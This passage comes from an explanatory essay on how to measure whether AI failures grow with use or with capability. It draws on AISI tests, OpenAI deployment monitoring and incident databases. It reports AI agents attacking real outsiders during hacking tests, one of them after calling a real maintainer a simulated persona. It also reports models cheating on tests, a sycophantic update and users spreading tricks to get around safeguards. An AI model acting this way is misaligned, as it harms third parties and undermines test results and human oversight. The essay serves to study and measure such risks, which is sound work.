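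The models' written reasoning suggests that a lack of capability prevented some attacks. When Opus 5 or Astra didn't go through with an attack, it had mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A model that stops at such an obstacle might continue if it were more capable, so GPT-5.5's perfect record may reflect a lack of skill. Greater capability could therefore raise the rate of severe harm even if a model's inclinations stayed the same.

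AISI also replayed a real incident with different models. In July, during one of its tests, Mythos 5 had tried to attack the maintainer of a real open-source project while describing him as a simulated persona. AISI simulated that moment and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm a real person. Unlike a historical record, a replay like this can compare models under the same circumstances.

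Milder misbehaviour has not followed the same pattern. When AISI checked how often models broke the rules of ordinary hacking tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder. Cheating therefore hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol, while attacks on outsiders went from none to 6.3%. The capability position predicts this, but it is one comparison between two quite different tests.

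When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, the opposite of AISI's result. Both findings could be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking task with its usual safeguards off. If so, the value of c for misbehaviour depends on what the models were doing, and anyone who quotes a value has to include that information.

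### Changing use and keeping the model

To measure b, a developer would do the reverse and release one unchanged model to more and more people. If failures per use stay the same at every stage, b is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 uses produce 20 failures and 1 million uses produce 4,000. Use has grown a hundredfold and failures two-hundredfold, so:

b = log(200) / log(100) ≈ 1.15

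If the first users are the keenest ones, the rate may rise later only because different people have joined. To avoid this, the developer could invite people at random from a waiting list. It would also have to leave the model and its safeguards unchanged between stages, which conflicts with fixing faults as they appear, or at least record every change.

Giving access to randomly selected individuals would still miss effects that pass between users. If someone in the first group posts a trick for getting around the safeguards, people in the next group will already know it when they start. Opening the model to whole countries or companies at different times would reveal some of this, since tricks would spread mostly within a group. Agents that recruit one another, as OpenAI's did in July, present the same problem. A developer would have to compare a few large groups of agents with many small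 ones, keeping the groups isolated from one another.

In August 2026, OpenAI lifted the message limit for free users and, in the same week, made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model. Any change in the failure rate could have come from either decision. Lifting the limit alone could have been a natural experiment in what happens when the same people use the same model more.

OpenAI first restricted Astra's use inside the company, then made the model more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. It monitors all of the model's tool use, by both staff and customers, so it should be able to count serious flags per million hours at each stage. The comparison would be imperfect because employees and customers do different work under different safeguards.

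This design works only for failures common enough to show up in the first stage.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

People who think use is decisive and people who think capability is decisive can both explain an incident after it happens. The first group can point to the thousands of agents OpenAI was running in July, and the second can point to what those agents managed to do. It is harder for either group to fit an incident to its view if both have to make numerical predictions beforehand.

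Suppose a developer is about to replace a model that has had two serious near misses per million agent-hours, and the same customers will go on using the new model for the same number of hours. Strict proportionality predicts two again. A critic who thinks the new model has crossed a threshold predicts ten. If near misses occur independently, observing four in the next million hours would favour the lower forecast by about 5 to 1, and observing nine would favour the higher one by more than 600 to 1. (These numbers are invented too.)

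People who give probabilities can be scored with a standard penalty:

penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. If it had put the chance of a solution at 5% and a model then solved it, its penalty would be 0.90, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. One bad forecast is little evidence about a forecaster, but a long series of forecasts would show whose theory was more useful.

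OpenAI's deployment simulation already tests the adoption-first claim in this way, but only for fairly common misbehaviour. A fair test for severe failures would need someone outside the company to define "severe" in advance and then judge the results.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both depend heavily on press coverage, so what they measure is closer to:

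reported incidents = actual incidents × share that gets reported

If 100 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches the news rises from 5% to 15%, the number in the database will rise from 5 to 15 a year, although nothing has become more dangerous. Journalists are likely to pay more attention to AI as more people use it and as it becomes more powerful, so some of the increase in coverage would make b or c larger in the equation.

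News coverage also distorts the comparison between minor and severe harms. An agent that breaks into a company gets reported, but a chatbot that gives somebody bad advice about their tax return doesn't, and the person may never find out. The databases are therefore most likely to miss the harms that are most likely to grow in proportion to use.

When many people share a model, counting incidents has another drawback, which is that the count doesn't reflect how many people each incident affected. If a database records OpenAI's sycophantic update as one incident, the count is the same whether the update reached 5 million people or 500 million, though the harm could be a hundred times greater in the second case.

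Incidents in private tests become known only if somebody discloses them. Järviniemi and colleagues list cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some of these may have become known because the Hugging Face attack prompted other organisations to check their records. If so, a graph of incidents by publication date would show a sharper rise in 2026 than occurred.

Neither database can provide the number of uses, which would have to come from developers. IIHS had the same difficulty with driverless cars whose owners reported crashes but not miles driven.

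### Reports with a denominator

AISI's account of its own incident in July is more useful than a news story because it includes the runs without an incident. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs (8%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 15%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and Sol for the other two. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as dangerous, because one run can include several actions and Mythos 5 may have had more runs. A table of runs by model would settle that. The 8% comes from a challenge that AISI singled out because something had gone wrong in it, so the average over all its tests is presumably much lower. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had turned on live internet access so that agents could download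 tools, and had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers. Both facts matter when comparing this rate with one from ordinary use.

Developers could publish similar figures every month. For each model version, they would give the number of conversations and agent-hours, the safeguards in place, and the failures at each level of severity, including those that did no damage. They would also have to say how they looked for failures, since a better monitor finds more of them.

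Such reports would make the effects of use and capability easier to separate, because people use models of different strengths at the same time. In August 2026, free ChatGPT users got Luna, which scores 156.2 on Epoch's index, while subscribers could use Sol, which scores 161.1. The weaker model probably had far more users. If Sol still had more serious failures per hour, that would be evidence that capability increases risk, though subscribers may also give their model harder and riskier work. A developer could control for this difference by randomly assigning some subscribers' ordinary tasks to the weaker model.

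Companies have a reason not to publish figures that make them look worse than a rival that monitors less well. A regulator could collect the reports confidentially and publish only totals, or require all companies to use the same definitions.

### Evidence about events that haven't happened

None of this measures catastrophes directly, because there have been none. The equation can't be used with a count of zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even a large collection of minor incidents can't replace the missing data, because b and c may be very different for bad advice and for an attack on a power grid.

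The evidence has to come from the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Tests on simulated networks show whether a model can carry out an attack, trials with volunteers show how much the model helps people, and tests like AISI's show whether the model would act without being asked. Exercises against real security teams could show how often defenders stop an attack.

Near misses can also help estimate how often serious damage would happen, if investigators record how far each one went. AISI's test distinguishes five stages, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Suppose that in 10,000 risky tasks, 1,000 agents look into an outsider, 100 prepare an attack, 10 try to carry it out, and none does serious damage. If the same one-in-ten ratio held for the last step, serious damage would happen about once in 10,000 such tasks. That ratio is a guess, because nobody has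 observed the last step, which may be much harder or much easier than the others.

The reason an agent stopped matters as much as the stage it reached. Ten agents that gave up because they couldn't get past a login page are a worse sign than ten that decided the attack was wrong, since the next model may get past the page. People who think risk comes mainly from capability should worry less if strong models keep refusing to attack in realistic tests where they could have succeeded and showed no sign of suspecting they were being tested. People who think risk comes mainly from use should worry more if near misses reach later stages with each new model while the hours of use stay the same.

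Tests of this kind mostly look for failures that researchers have already seen. AISI built its supply-chain test from incidents that summer, and found the same behaviour in several other models. AISI describes spotting failures that no earlier model has shown as "an urgent and open technical question", Help Net Security reports.
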